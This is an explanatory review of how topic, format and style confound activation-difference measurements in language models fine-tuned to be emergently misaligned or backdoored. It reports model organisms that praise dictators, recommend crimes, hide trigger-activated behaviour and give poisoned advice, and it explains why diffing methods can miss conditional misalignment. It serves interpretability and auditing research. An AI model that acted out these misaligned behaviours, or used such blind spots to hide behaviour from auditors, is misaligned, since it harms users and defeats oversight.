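# Format, style and topic confounds in activation differences after misalignment fine-tuning

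## What does an activation difference contain besides the trait?

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies fine-tune to turn a general text predictor into an assistant. Safety researchers also fine-tune to give a model a known fault and then study it. Such a test model (most authors call it a "model organism") might recommend reckless investments, hide a secret word from the user, or lean towards one diagnosis when the patient is a woman. Because the researchers chose the fault, they know the right answer and can check any method for looking inside models against it.

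Research on a model deliberately trained to have a fault depends on the fault being there and on not too much else having changed. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed eleven earlier projects in *How to train your model organism*. All eleven reported how often the model showed the intended behaviour, but only one fully reported whether its activations still looked natural. Activations are the numbers a model computes on its way from input to output. Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's gives the activation difference, which researchers often use as a second check that the model acquired the trait. This takes less work than sampling and grading thousands of answers, and it can reveal a change that rarely shows in the model's behaviour. But the difference also reflects the subject, layout and tone of the harmful training examples, as well as some shift in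 activations that almost any training causes.

### The insecure-code example

Much of the work concerns emergent misalignment, broad misaligned behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 with a dataset of 6,000 programming requests. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe the examples as ordinary coding requests followed by code with a security hole, such as one that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. No comment or other text mentions the flaw. After this training, models gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, mentions praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes. Nadaf also notes that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on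 the questions, at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither of two control datasets produced the broad effect. In one, the same requests receive safe code. In the other, the code is still vulnerable, but the request presents it as teaching material for a security course. This educational version is more informative because its code is nearly identical to the harmful version and only the implied intent differs. It is the main reason to call the result a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way across topics and formats, rather than just a set of bad coding habits.

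The recipe does not always work, however. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on identical data in two ways. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, 3.4% of answers were misaligned; when they updated all the weights, 0.3% were. Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter model reversed the expected order, with 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers after insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version. Behavioural rates this low and unsteady are a reason to want an internal measurement as well.

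*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that such a model's answers to new questions become both more harmful and more code-like. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found lower misalignment scores for insecure code than for bad advice on subjects such as health or car maintenance. They suspect that part of the gap comes from the model's tendency to reply in code, which their grader does not count as misaligned. The format hid some of the trait from this behavioural test, but it can just as easily make the trait look stronger in an activation measurement.

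### Activations, differences and rulers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Two kinds of component make these additions. Attention moves information between positions, while the multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Nadaf's model has 48 layers and 5,120 numbers per vector, so a text of 100 tokens yields 4,800 such vectors.

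The activation difference compares the two models at one layer and one position on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

δ = h_ft − h_base

where h_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation and h_base is that of the model before this round of fine-tuning (usually a chat assistant already, despite the name). A single δ is noisy, so researchers average over many texts. Whatever varies from text to text tends to cancel, and what the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the text remains. Practice differs on the details: Minder and colleagues average over 10,000 passages of general text, at each of the first five token positions in the middle layer, while Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised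 Finetuning*, use the last token of 115 neutral prompts.

An averaged δ is still a list of several thousand numbers with no labels. To ask whether it contains a particular trait, a researcher needs a ruler, and the usual one is a trait direction. The recipe is to collect activations on text that shows the trait and on text that does not, take the mean of each group, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

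u = (mean with trait − mean without trait) / (length of that difference)

For harmlessness, Nghiem and colleagues wrote five system prompts that describe a safe and responsible AI and five that describe an AI without safety constraints. They paired each prompt with 30 questions, which gave 150 activations for each set of prompts. Drake and Eberstadt built their "persona" direction from a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

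The projection δ·u measures how far fine-tuning moved the model along the trait direction u, with positive values meaning movement towards the trait. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Because u has unit length, the result equals the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between δ and u. A model can therefore have a large projection mainly because its activations moved a long way. In Drake and Eberstadt's results, the smallest adapter had a projection of +15.1 on the persona direction and full fine-tuning had one of −16.1. The two are similar in size, but full fine-tuning had moved the activations about 1.75 times as far, and its cosine was −0.10, compared with +0.17 for the adapter.

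The cosine of +0.17 between δ and the persona direction, when squared, shows that about 3% of δ's squared length lies along that direction. The share is this small even though the model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, more than any other adapter in the series. Some of the disposition may lie outside any single direction, so 3% is not a firm estimate of the trait's size. Still, most of the change that fine-tuning made to these activations was not along the persona direction.

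### The difference as a sum of parts

A convenient way to think about the remainder is to write the difference as a sum of vectors:

δ ≈ topic + format + style + general drift + disposition

For a model trained on insecure code, the topic part of the activation difference comes from every example being about programming. The format part comes from the length of the answers and from code blocks where a chat assistant would normally write sentences. The style part comes from the tone of the training answers, such as how curt or confident they are. General drift is the part that appears whether the fine-tuning data are harmful or harmless. Disposition is the trait the researcher was looking for.

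There is some justification for treating an activation difference as a sum. The residual stream is a sum, and considerable evidence suggests that models represent many concepts as approximate directions in activation space. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, run a synthetic test in which an activation is one feature of interest plus others, each a direction multiplied by a strength. If activations have this form, so does the difference between two of them.

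The sum is still an approximation. The layers that write into the residual stream are not linear, and training on harmful code may produce something that neither harmful prose nor harmless code would produce alone. Researchers can measure only the total, so they have to infer the terms by changing the training data and measuring again. For example, they can subtract the difference found in a harmless twin, a model trained with the same prompts and recipe but aligned answers. The boundaries between the terms depend on which models are compared. Secure code shares its topic and most of its format with insecure code, so a study that compares only models trained on these two will count the effects of topic and format as general drift.

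The parts of an activation difference don't have to be orthogonal. If they were, projecting the difference onto the direction of one part would pick up nothing from the others. But models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the directions can't all be orthogonal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features represented as directions in a plane, each 72 degrees from its neighbours. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, projecting onto one of them gives 1.31, of which 0.31 comes from the other.

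How much the parts overlap in a real model has to be measured for each pair. Nadaf extracted one set of directions for persona and another for style, and found an overlap of 0.182 on a scale where random sets would score about 0.0016. Most of the persona structure therefore lies outside style, but a pure change of style would still show up along the persona directions. By contrast, Drake and Eberstadt found that their persona direction was almost at right angles to the direction that separates a chat assistant from its untuned predecessor, with an average cosine of 0.04 to 0.06. Where parts do overlap, their squared lengths no longer add up to the squared length of δ, so the trait's share of δ has no single value.

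### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that activations have three dimensions, and that these happen to be clean, mutually perpendicular axes for topic, format and trait. Fine-tuning on harmful code produces the difference

δ = (8, 4, 1)

The model has moved 8 units in topic, 4 in format and 1 in the trait, so the activation difference δ has length √(64 + 16 + 1) = 9. The trait accounts for 1/81 of the squared length, a little over 1%, while topic accounts for 79%. Anyone who inspected δ directly would therefore mostly see the topic, which is programming.

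A perfect ruler, u = (0, 0, 1), would ignore all that and read 1. But suppose that the harmful answers used to build the ruler contained more code than the harmless ones, so that the two means differ by (0, 3, 4). Scaled to length one, the ruler is

u = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Format accounts for most of this direction's reading on the model, even though the direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true trait axis, which many researchers would consider good. The reading is 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2, of which format contributes 2.4.

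A second hypothetical model, trained on harmless code, picks up the topic and format but not the trait, so δ = (8, 4, 0). The same measurement gives 2.4 for this model.

In this example, someone who measures only the second model and takes a clearly positive reading as proof of the trait would report a trait that is absent. Someone who measures only the first model would be right that the trait is present but would overstate it more than threefold. Dividing by the length of δ does not help much, since the cosines are 0.36 for the model with the trait and 0.27 for the model without it. Comparing models along the same direction is also unreliable, because a harmless model with a somewhat stronger code habit, δ = (8, 6, 0), would read 3.6 and rank above the misaligned one.

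The topic component of the difference δ was twice as large as the format component, but it added nothing to the projection onto u because u had no topic component. Format did contribute because it was present in both δ and u, and the size of its contribution is the product of the two amounts. A modest confound that u shares can therefore dominate a projection, even when a larger confound in δ has no effect on it.

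### Where a confound gets in

A confound is a property of the training or test data that varies with the trait and can produce the same measurement. It can enter through the training data, the text on which the activations are measured, or the examples that define the trait direction.

Minder and colleagues suggest that when every training example shares a subject, a model can lower its training error by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. They computed the activation difference on unrelated web text for a model trained on risky financial advice, and when they translated it into words, they got "stocks", "options" and "investments". The same reasoning should apply to format when all 6,000 training examples are code. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns activation differences into written descriptions.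 For emergently misaligned models, the descriptions gave more prominence to format than to the subject of the training data. A comparison can also pick up side effects of fine-tuning and miss the trait entirely. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods that compare models through their outputs reported real differences that were by-products of the fine-tuning, but both missed that one test model had learned to assume the user is a woman.

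An activation difference between two models can reflect differences in their input as well as in their training. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, describes a common case in which the chat assistant receives a prompt wrapped in its usual conversation markers and the untuned model receives the bare prompt. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's then mixes the effect of training with the effect of the markers. The inputs also differ if each model reads its own answers. A model trained on insecure code will often read code while the original reads prose, and even two identical models would show a difference if one read code and the other read prose.

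In the invented case, the trait direction is skewed because of the examples used to find it. Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that a direction found from a limited set of contrasting examples may also pick up factors that occur alongside the intended one. Work measuring whether a model can tell that it is being tested provides clear evidence of this. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the task text identical, changed only the wording that announced a test or ordinary use, and got substantially different directions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same concern about page layout.

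These routes are not independent. Researchers often build a misalignment direction from the answers of the models they intend to measure, as Drake and Eberstadt did for some of their comparisons. If those models have learned to answer in code, and their misaligned answers contain more code than their aligned ones, then format enters both δ and u, which produces a false reading.

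## How much of the difference reflects the topic of the training data?

The topic of the training data is the easiest part of an activation difference to recognise, because it has its own vocabulary. For example, "stocks" and "investments" turned up for the model trained on risky financial advice. Most of the evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, who developed a way to put activation differences into words and applied it to 33 test models. For nearly all of them, they could recover at least the rough subject of the fine-tuning data, even when the models were reading unrelated text. It is harder to say how much of each difference the topic accounts for, and researchers have since disagreed about whether the usual remedy removes the topic's contribution.

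### How the Activation Difference Lens works

Minder and colleagues' method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs no access to the fine-tuning data. It starts from the five averages of δ already described, written δ̄, one for each of the first five token positions across 10,000 web passages. Activations at one position depend only on the text up to that point, so each model has to read only five tokens per passage. The researchers decode each δ̄ into tokens in two ways, then use δ̄ to steer the model.

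The simpler decoder is Logit Lens. A language model ends with a step that turns its last vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Logit Lens applies that step directly to δ̄, skipping the second half of the network. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that δ̄ would promote if it reached the output unchanged. Later layers usually change it, so the readout is rough.

Patchscope uses the model's own later layers to translate δ̄ into tokens. The fine-tuned model reads a short prompt that repeats arbitrary words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. This pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes last. At the question mark, the researchers replace the middle-layer activation with a multiple of δ̄ and record which tokens the model predicts next. They do this with three sets of words and keep only tokens that rank highly with all three,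 which filters out words from the prompt itself. They also try 30 multiples, and another language model picks the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens.

Minder and colleagues steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ̄ to its activations at every position while it answers 20 ordinary chat requests. They use the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent. One request was for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the steered model trained on risky financial advice responded with a pitch for high-growth stocks. To score the effect, they convert the steered answers and the training examples into vectors that represent their meaning, and compute the cosine similarity between them.

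### Results on 33 test models

Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Six were emergently misaligned after training on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. Another six played a guessing game in which they hid a word from the user, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The underlying models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

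At the most informative of the five positions, 20 to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. The pattern was the same but weaker with Logit Lens. As a baseline, Minder and colleagues decoded each model's average activations without subtracting the other's, and found far fewer relevant tokens. Steered answers were also much closer to the training data than unsteered ones.

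A language model judged which tokens were relevant, using a description of the fine-tuning and a list of the most frequent words in the training data. A word related to the topic of the training data would therefore count whether or not it hinted at the trait. The score also depends on which model is the judge. Minder and colleagues compared three, and the one used for the main results counted the most tokens as relevant, although the activation difference scored above the baselines with all three.

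A figure of 80% is the share of words in a list that relate to the topic, not the share of δ̄ that topic makes up. If most of δ̄ were general drift that corresponds to no particular word, the small remainder could still fill the list with financial terms. A decoder of this kind shows that the topic is present and readable, but it does not measure the length of the topic component relative to the other parts.

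The lens also picks up more than the topic. Minder and colleagues describe the steered text as similar to the training data in both format and content, and their similarity score cannot separate the two. The cat model is a clearer case. Its training data contained only numbers, yet "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among its ten most likely Patchscope tokens, so the lens recovered an acquired preference that appeared nowhere in the training text. This is only one model, but it shows that such traces can reflect more than the surface of the data.

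The traces extend beyond the first five tokens. Minder and colleagues followed them through the first 128 positions on three small models. The most informative position varied with the model and the training data. Later positions generally carried less information, though still some, plausibly because a model has little text to respond to at the start of a passage, so whatever fine-tuning adds regardless of the text stands out there. Measuring at the end of a prompt would therefore reduce the topic's influence without removing it.

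Results also varied by layer. The share of relevant tokens rose towards the last layer, while steering worked best from the middle layers. *Diff Mining* (2026) moves past the last layer to the models' output and ignores internal activations. It compares the two models' next-token scores on general text and ranks tokens by how often they appear among the largest changes. A topic habit strong enough to alter these scores affects what the model is likely to write, at least slightly, even on unrelated text.

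### Why finding the topic is not finding the trait

To test whether the traces are useful to an investigator, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the decoded tokens along with steered and unsteered answers to the 20 requests. It could then ask both the original and the fine-tuned model a limited number of questions before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Competing agents received only the unsteered answers and could also ask questions. Another model, given the actual purpose, graded each description from 1 to 5.

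| Agent's information | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results and chat | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens gives a large advantage even when the agent is a weaker, non-reasoning model. With that agent, 97% of descriptions reached grade 2 with the lens and 12% without it, although these figures come from a single run and the main ones are averages of five.

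Minder and colleagues describe grade 2 as identifying the "broad finetuning objective". For the emergently misaligned models, an agent earns a 2 under their rubric if it roughly names the subject, such as medicine or business, even if it doesn't mention that the advice was bad. For a 3, it must either name the subject and hint that something is wrong, or say that the model is misaligned. For a 4, it must name the subject and call the training unsafe, and for a 5 it must also say that the model may be misaligned as a result. An agent could therefore score 2 on all six misaligned models without noticing anything wrong.

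The 91% is therefore weak evidence about whether the lens can find a misaligned disposition. It is also an average dominated by the 20 false-fact models, for which identifying the rough topic is again enough to score a 2. More relevantly, the agent, using only the lens results, reliably detected misaligned training data or anomalous behaviour in three of the six emergently misaligned models. Even this may overstate how well the lens finds a misaligned disposition, since an agent can recognise reckless investment tips without learning whether the model also misbehaves on other subjects.

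One check would be to run the lens on a model trained on sound medical advice. If the top tokens are again medical, they are evidence only of medical training. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) make this point about the whole family of methods in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They study backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on, and argue that a comparison with the original model alone cannot show whether a method has detected the backdoor or just the fine-tuning. They therefore trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and these controls showed that two apparent detections were not successful. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly states that existing comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base fail to isolate the unusual behaviour an auditor wants to find.

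### Narrow and broad fine-tuning

Companies train their chat assistants on a wide mixture of tasks. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) argued that results from narrow training may not carry over to training on a wide mixture. A narrow dataset leaves most of a model's behaviour out of the training objective, so nothing in the training discourages odd changes elsewhere, such as a constant focus on finance.

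In the first of two tests of the contrast, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat assistant in the subtraction with the pretrained model it was built from. The difference then contained everything the company had done to create the assistant, plus a comparatively small round of training on false facts. The agent's grades for five false facts on two models did not fall significantly, although the decoded traces became weaker and one would expect the larger change to obscure the smaller one.

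They then compared three pretrained models with their chat versions to look for traces of chat tuning itself. The decoded tokens and steered answers showed no clear difference from the baselines. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese tokens at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, with meanings like "on this basis", and it is unclear whether these are related to chat.

This second test is weaker than it looks. Minder and colleagues did not have the companies' training data, so they gave the judge a generic description of chat tuning and used a public chat dataset to compute the similarity scores. Chat tuning also has no single subject whose vocabulary could appear in a list of 20 tokens, and it may change activations a lot in directions that have no obvious name. The evidence supports the claim that narrow training leaves unusually readable traces, but not that chat tuning changes activations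 less.

Some intermediate cases fit the same pattern. Minder and colleagues examined three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images, using more varied datasets than those of the test models. The topic was almost absent from the decoded tokens, though it still had a small effect in steering. Even so, an agent with only the lens results described the training better than one that could ask 50 questions. The questioning agent was at a disadvantage because the agents could not send images.

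### Overfitting to a constant theme

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting, in which a model adapts to peculiarities of its training examples and becomes worse at handling other text. Training never penalizes the model for representing the shared subject all the time, because every training text is about that subject.

This explanation has a testable consequence. Removing the constant shift should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text. To remove it, the researchers run the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text and replace the fine-tuned activation with

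h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The patched activation h̃ therefore equals the original model's activation along δ̄ and the fine-tuned model's in all other directions. For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and δ̄ points along the first axis. If the original activation is (2, 5) and the fine-tuned one is (10, 6), the patched activation is (2, 6). Patching removes the shift of 8 along δ̄ but keeps the shift of 1 along the other axis.

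The measured effect is the change in loss, a score of how badly the model predicts the next token:

effect = loss with h̃ − loss with h_ft

A positive effect means that the shift along δ̄ was helping. The baseline is the effect of replacing activations along 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat text. Purely random directions would have been too weak a baseline, since much of the network may hardly respond to them.

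On the fine-tuning data, the effect was clearly positive for all three models tested, averaged over three sets of false facts. On ordinary text, it was negative for Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model, as the overfitting explanation predicts, but slightly positive for Gemma3 1B, about as large as that model's baseline. Minder and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to how far fine-tuning had moved the model's activations overall. When two models differ that much, inserting the original model's values along almost any direction causes disruption, which would hide a small benefit. This explanation is reasonable, and the raised baseline supports it, but the predicted negative effect on ordinary text appeared in only two of the three models.

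The experiment shows that the constant shift is useful on the training data and, in those two models, harmful elsewhere. Anything common to all the examples, including their format, would produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that the shift consists of topic. In a dataset of bad medical advice, every example shares the bad intent as well as the medical topic, and a model could lower its loss by representing both all the time. Overfitting to a constant theme therefore explains how a topic gets into δ̄, but the trait could be in δ̄ too. The researchers ran this test only on false-fact models, so it cannot establish how much of the shift in misaligned models reflects topic and how much reflects the trait.

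Minder and colleagues tried to block the shift during training. They repeated the fine-tuning while subtracting the five δ̄ directions from the middle layer at every step, so that the model could not use them there. The traces shrank only modestly, possibly because a model can represent the same theme along other directions or in other layers. If so, subtracting one vector after training would not completely remove the topic either.

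### Mixing in unrelated data

If the problem is that all the examples share a theme, adding examples without that theme should help. Minder and colleagues trained three small models on 40,000 false-fact documents mixed with between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of general web text (ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2).

Even the 1:0.1 mixture reduced the traces substantially. At 1:1, no agent achieved an average grade above 2, and at 1:2 the steered answers were close to the unsteered baseline in every model. In Qwen3 1.7B, some relevant tokens remained at all ratios. In the projection experiment, the effect of δ̄ on the fine-tuning data was also smaller, about half as large in the 1:2 models as in the unmixed ones. An earlier abstract of the study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences*, described mixing as enough to remove the bias, but the later version says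 "mostly remove".

Mixing in unrelated data can also weaken what the model learns. Minder and colleagues measured belief in the false facts with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model weighs a true account against a false one. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline at a ratio of 1:0.1, but belief in the facts fell as well. Belief fell less in the other two models. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened both the traces and the belief. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while the model still learns its target.

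If a mixed model believes the facts less firmly, its traces may be fainter partly for that reason. To address this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 models from two small base models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Within each quirk, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed the behaviour about equally often, then compared them.

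Mixing at 1:1 no longer had a consistent effect when behaviour was held at the same level. Eight comparisons on one of the base models used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two of them, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. Logit Lens results pointed moderately towards weaker traces after mixing, though many readings were too close to noise to use. There was too little steering data to draw a conclusion.

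The study casts doubt on mixing as a general solution and suggests that some of the original improvement came from weaker learning. That explanation is most plausible for Llama, where the loss of belief was largest. However, the study is not a direct replication. It used different decoders for its main comparison, collected activations on chat conversations, and accidentally mixed in chat data with many duplicates.

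Szablewski and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the training data affect the reading independently of the trait. They trained the submarine quirk a second time, with the same methods and to the same strength, but on newly generated synthetic data. The resulting models were generally harder to read. Two models can show the same quirk equally strongly but give different activation readings because their datasets differed. The researchers did not identify which properties of the data were responsible, so topic is only one candidate.

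Models were often hardest to interpret when the quirk was part of a broad training stage from the start. To train these models, Szablewski and colleagues altered a subset of the data in an existing round of preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The difficulty of interpreting these models fits the overfitting explanation better than the mixing results do, because half the examples in a 1:1 mixture still share one theme, while the altered data are spread through a varied collection.

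### Mixing when the trait is misalignment

The mixing results so far concern false facts and harmless quirks. A false fact about cakes is hard to separate from the topic of cakes, but misalignment is supposed to extend beyond the topic on which a model learned it. Evidence from misaligned models is therefore needed to show whether mixing removes the topic and leaves the trait.

In a smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues retrained models on harmful advice about finance, medicine and sports, with and without ordinary chat data added. Adding chat data weakened the traces, but they remained strong enough for an agent with the lens to outperform one with 50 questions. Misalignment persisted, and the choice of subject affected its rate far more than mixing did. This is the most direct evidence that part of the activation difference is not needed for misalignment, since some of what made the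 unmixed models readable could disappear while their misaligned behaviour stayed roughly the same. What remained in δ̄ may include the misaligned disposition, but the agent's continued success does not prove it, because the agent still gets credit for identifying the topic.

Diluting the training data more heavily with unrelated text does not reliably remove misalignment either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined a model trained on synthetic documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to get a high score). When unrelated text made up half of the training data, the model had a higher misalignment score than the baseline. Raising that share to 90% and then 99% increased the score slightly. This shows that a small proportion of relevant data can be enough to produce the behaviour, but the experiment did not measure activation differences.

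A faint trace on unrelated text can also mean that the behaviour has become conditional. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty for differing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. In one model, which brought up whales whenever its trigger appeared, the penalty pushed the relevant words far down the lens's ranking, because the lens can only find backdoors that affect ordinary text.

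Something similar can happen without such a penalty. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of recipes in which those for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. With 10, 20 or 30% poisoned recipes, the models gave no misaligned answers to generic questions. They did give misaligned answers when the question involved fish or the sea, and more often when the share of poisoned recipes was higher. The normal recipes had taught the models to behave well on other topics. Few of 10,000 general web passages are likely to open with fish, so for a model like this the average activation difference over those passages could be small and not reflect the misaligned behaviour at all.

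## How does the text the models read change the result?

The result of an activation comparison depends on the text that researchers give the two models, as the models trained on poisoned fish recipes suggest. Researchers usually choose one of four kinds of text.

| Text | Same for both models? | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated web text | Yes | Exposes changes that are present all the time | Can miss behaviour that needs a question or a trigger |
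| Neutral chat prompts | Yes | Closer to how people use the model | Can miss behaviour tied to a particular context |
| Prompts like the training data | Yes | The trained behaviour is most active here | So are the topic and format of the training data |
| Each model's own answers | No | Records the behaviour as it happens | Adds the differences between the two texts |

Web text was enough for Minder and colleagues to recover the topic of the training data, but a disposition may need more prompting to appear, and neutral chat prompts don't always provide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, DeepSeek-V3.1 models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless chat data looked aligned on the standard questions. With a system prompt about coding, they gave misaligned answers, and did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code.

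When each model reads its own answers, the trait appears in the text, but the text also differs between models, so a difference in activations could come from either the text or the model.

### Separating a change in the model from a change in the text

Suppose both models answer the same prompt, and call the original model's answer y_base and the fine-tuned model's answer y_ft. If each model reads its own answer, the activation difference is h_ft(y_ft) − h_base(y_base). Now subtract and add h_base(y_ft), the activation of the original model when it reads the fine-tuned model's answer. The total stays the same, but it splits into two parts:

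h_ft(y_ft) − h_base(y_base) = [h_ft(y_ft) − h_base(y_ft)] + [h_base(y_ft) − h_base(y_base)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same text, so it measures a change in the model. The second compares two texts in the same model, so it measures a difference between the texts and would have the same value if a person had written those two answers.

The text can change the result a lot when one model reads code and the other reads prose. After training on insecure code, models from four families put more code into their answers to 115 non-coding prompts, according to *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

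The text change carries some information about the trait. If the fine-tuned model's answers are more harmful, the original model's activations will probably reflect that when it reads them. But anyone could learn the same thing by reading the answers, so the text change is not an independent check on the model's behaviour.

The size of each part also depends on how one makes the split. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have these readings along a trait direction:

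| | Original model's answers | Fine-tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model reads | 1 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned model reads | 2 | 7 |

The own-answer difference is 7 − 1 = 6. On the fine-tuned model's answers, the change in the model is 7 − 4 = 3, which leaves 3 for the text. On the original model's answers, the change in the model is 2 − 1 = 1, which leaves 5 for the text. Both calculations are correct, but they give different splits because the fine-tuned model responds more strongly to its own kind of text. A researcher needs all four readings to notice this.

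One method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* measures only the change in text. It runs both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and analyses Llama's activations with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. The method counts how often each feature is active on each model's answers. Llama is also given the prompts, because the meaning of an answer like "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. The method doesn't use the activations of the two compared models, so it cannot detect a change that leaves their answers the same.

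### What identical text removes, and what it can miss

If both models read the same text y, the text change is h_base(y) − h_base(y) = 0, so only the change in the model remains.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used identical text to compare three small models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They built a trait direction for each model from the same pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved activations towards that direction at the last token of the prompt, before any answer began. At layer 23 of 36, cosine similarity with the direction rose by 0.07 to 0.09 on average, and it rose on all ten prompts in every model. Differences between answers could not have affected this measurement directly, but Haseeb and Tahir note that the direction itself may encode the content or style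 of the answers used to build it.

Haseeb and Tahir gave all three models the same answer pairs. The medical model had written all of them, and the researchers warn that this may bias the results. They also measured how much fine-tuning raised each model's preference for the misaligned answer over the aligned one, based on the probability the model gave to each. On ten held-out pairs, the increases were almost the same for the three models (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290). When the models wrote their own answers to a larger set of questions, the finance model's answers were misaligned 34.5% of the time and the other two models' about 27%. The question sets differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the researchers' caution that measurements on fixed answers do not estimate how often a model misbehaves.

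The same text can also be more familiar to one model than to the other. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models process their own writing differently from other text. The study measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its prediction over many possible next tokens and low when it is confident. When five large models read their own and one another's answers to 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Another test kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced only the assistant's turns with another model's. The activation patterns that tracked surprise and entropy then occupied a part of activation space almost perpendicular to the one they occupied when the model read its own turns.

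If both models read y_ft, the fine-tuned model reads its own writing and the original model reads another model's. This difference may account for part of the apparent change in the model. The effect is probably smaller here than in these experiments, which mostly compared unrelated models, and a fine-tuned model is much more similar to its original. In the experiments, the effect was nearly absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. Web text avoids most of the imbalance because neither model wrote it.

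When researchers make the original model read a misaligned answer, it could react to the harm or notice that it didn't write the answer. Either reaction would then affect the activation difference. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish assistant text that someone else supplied or altered from text it produced itself. A model that refuses to continue a harmful passage may have noticed the tampering, or it may just be reacting to the harm.

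Even on neutral text, the change in the model includes whatever topic, format and general drift the model has absorbed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the same 44 questions through misaligned and aligned fine-tunes of four chat models. They classified by hand the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most. Most of these features had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned prompt structure, conversation format or single tokens, but a minority concerned jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or refusal.

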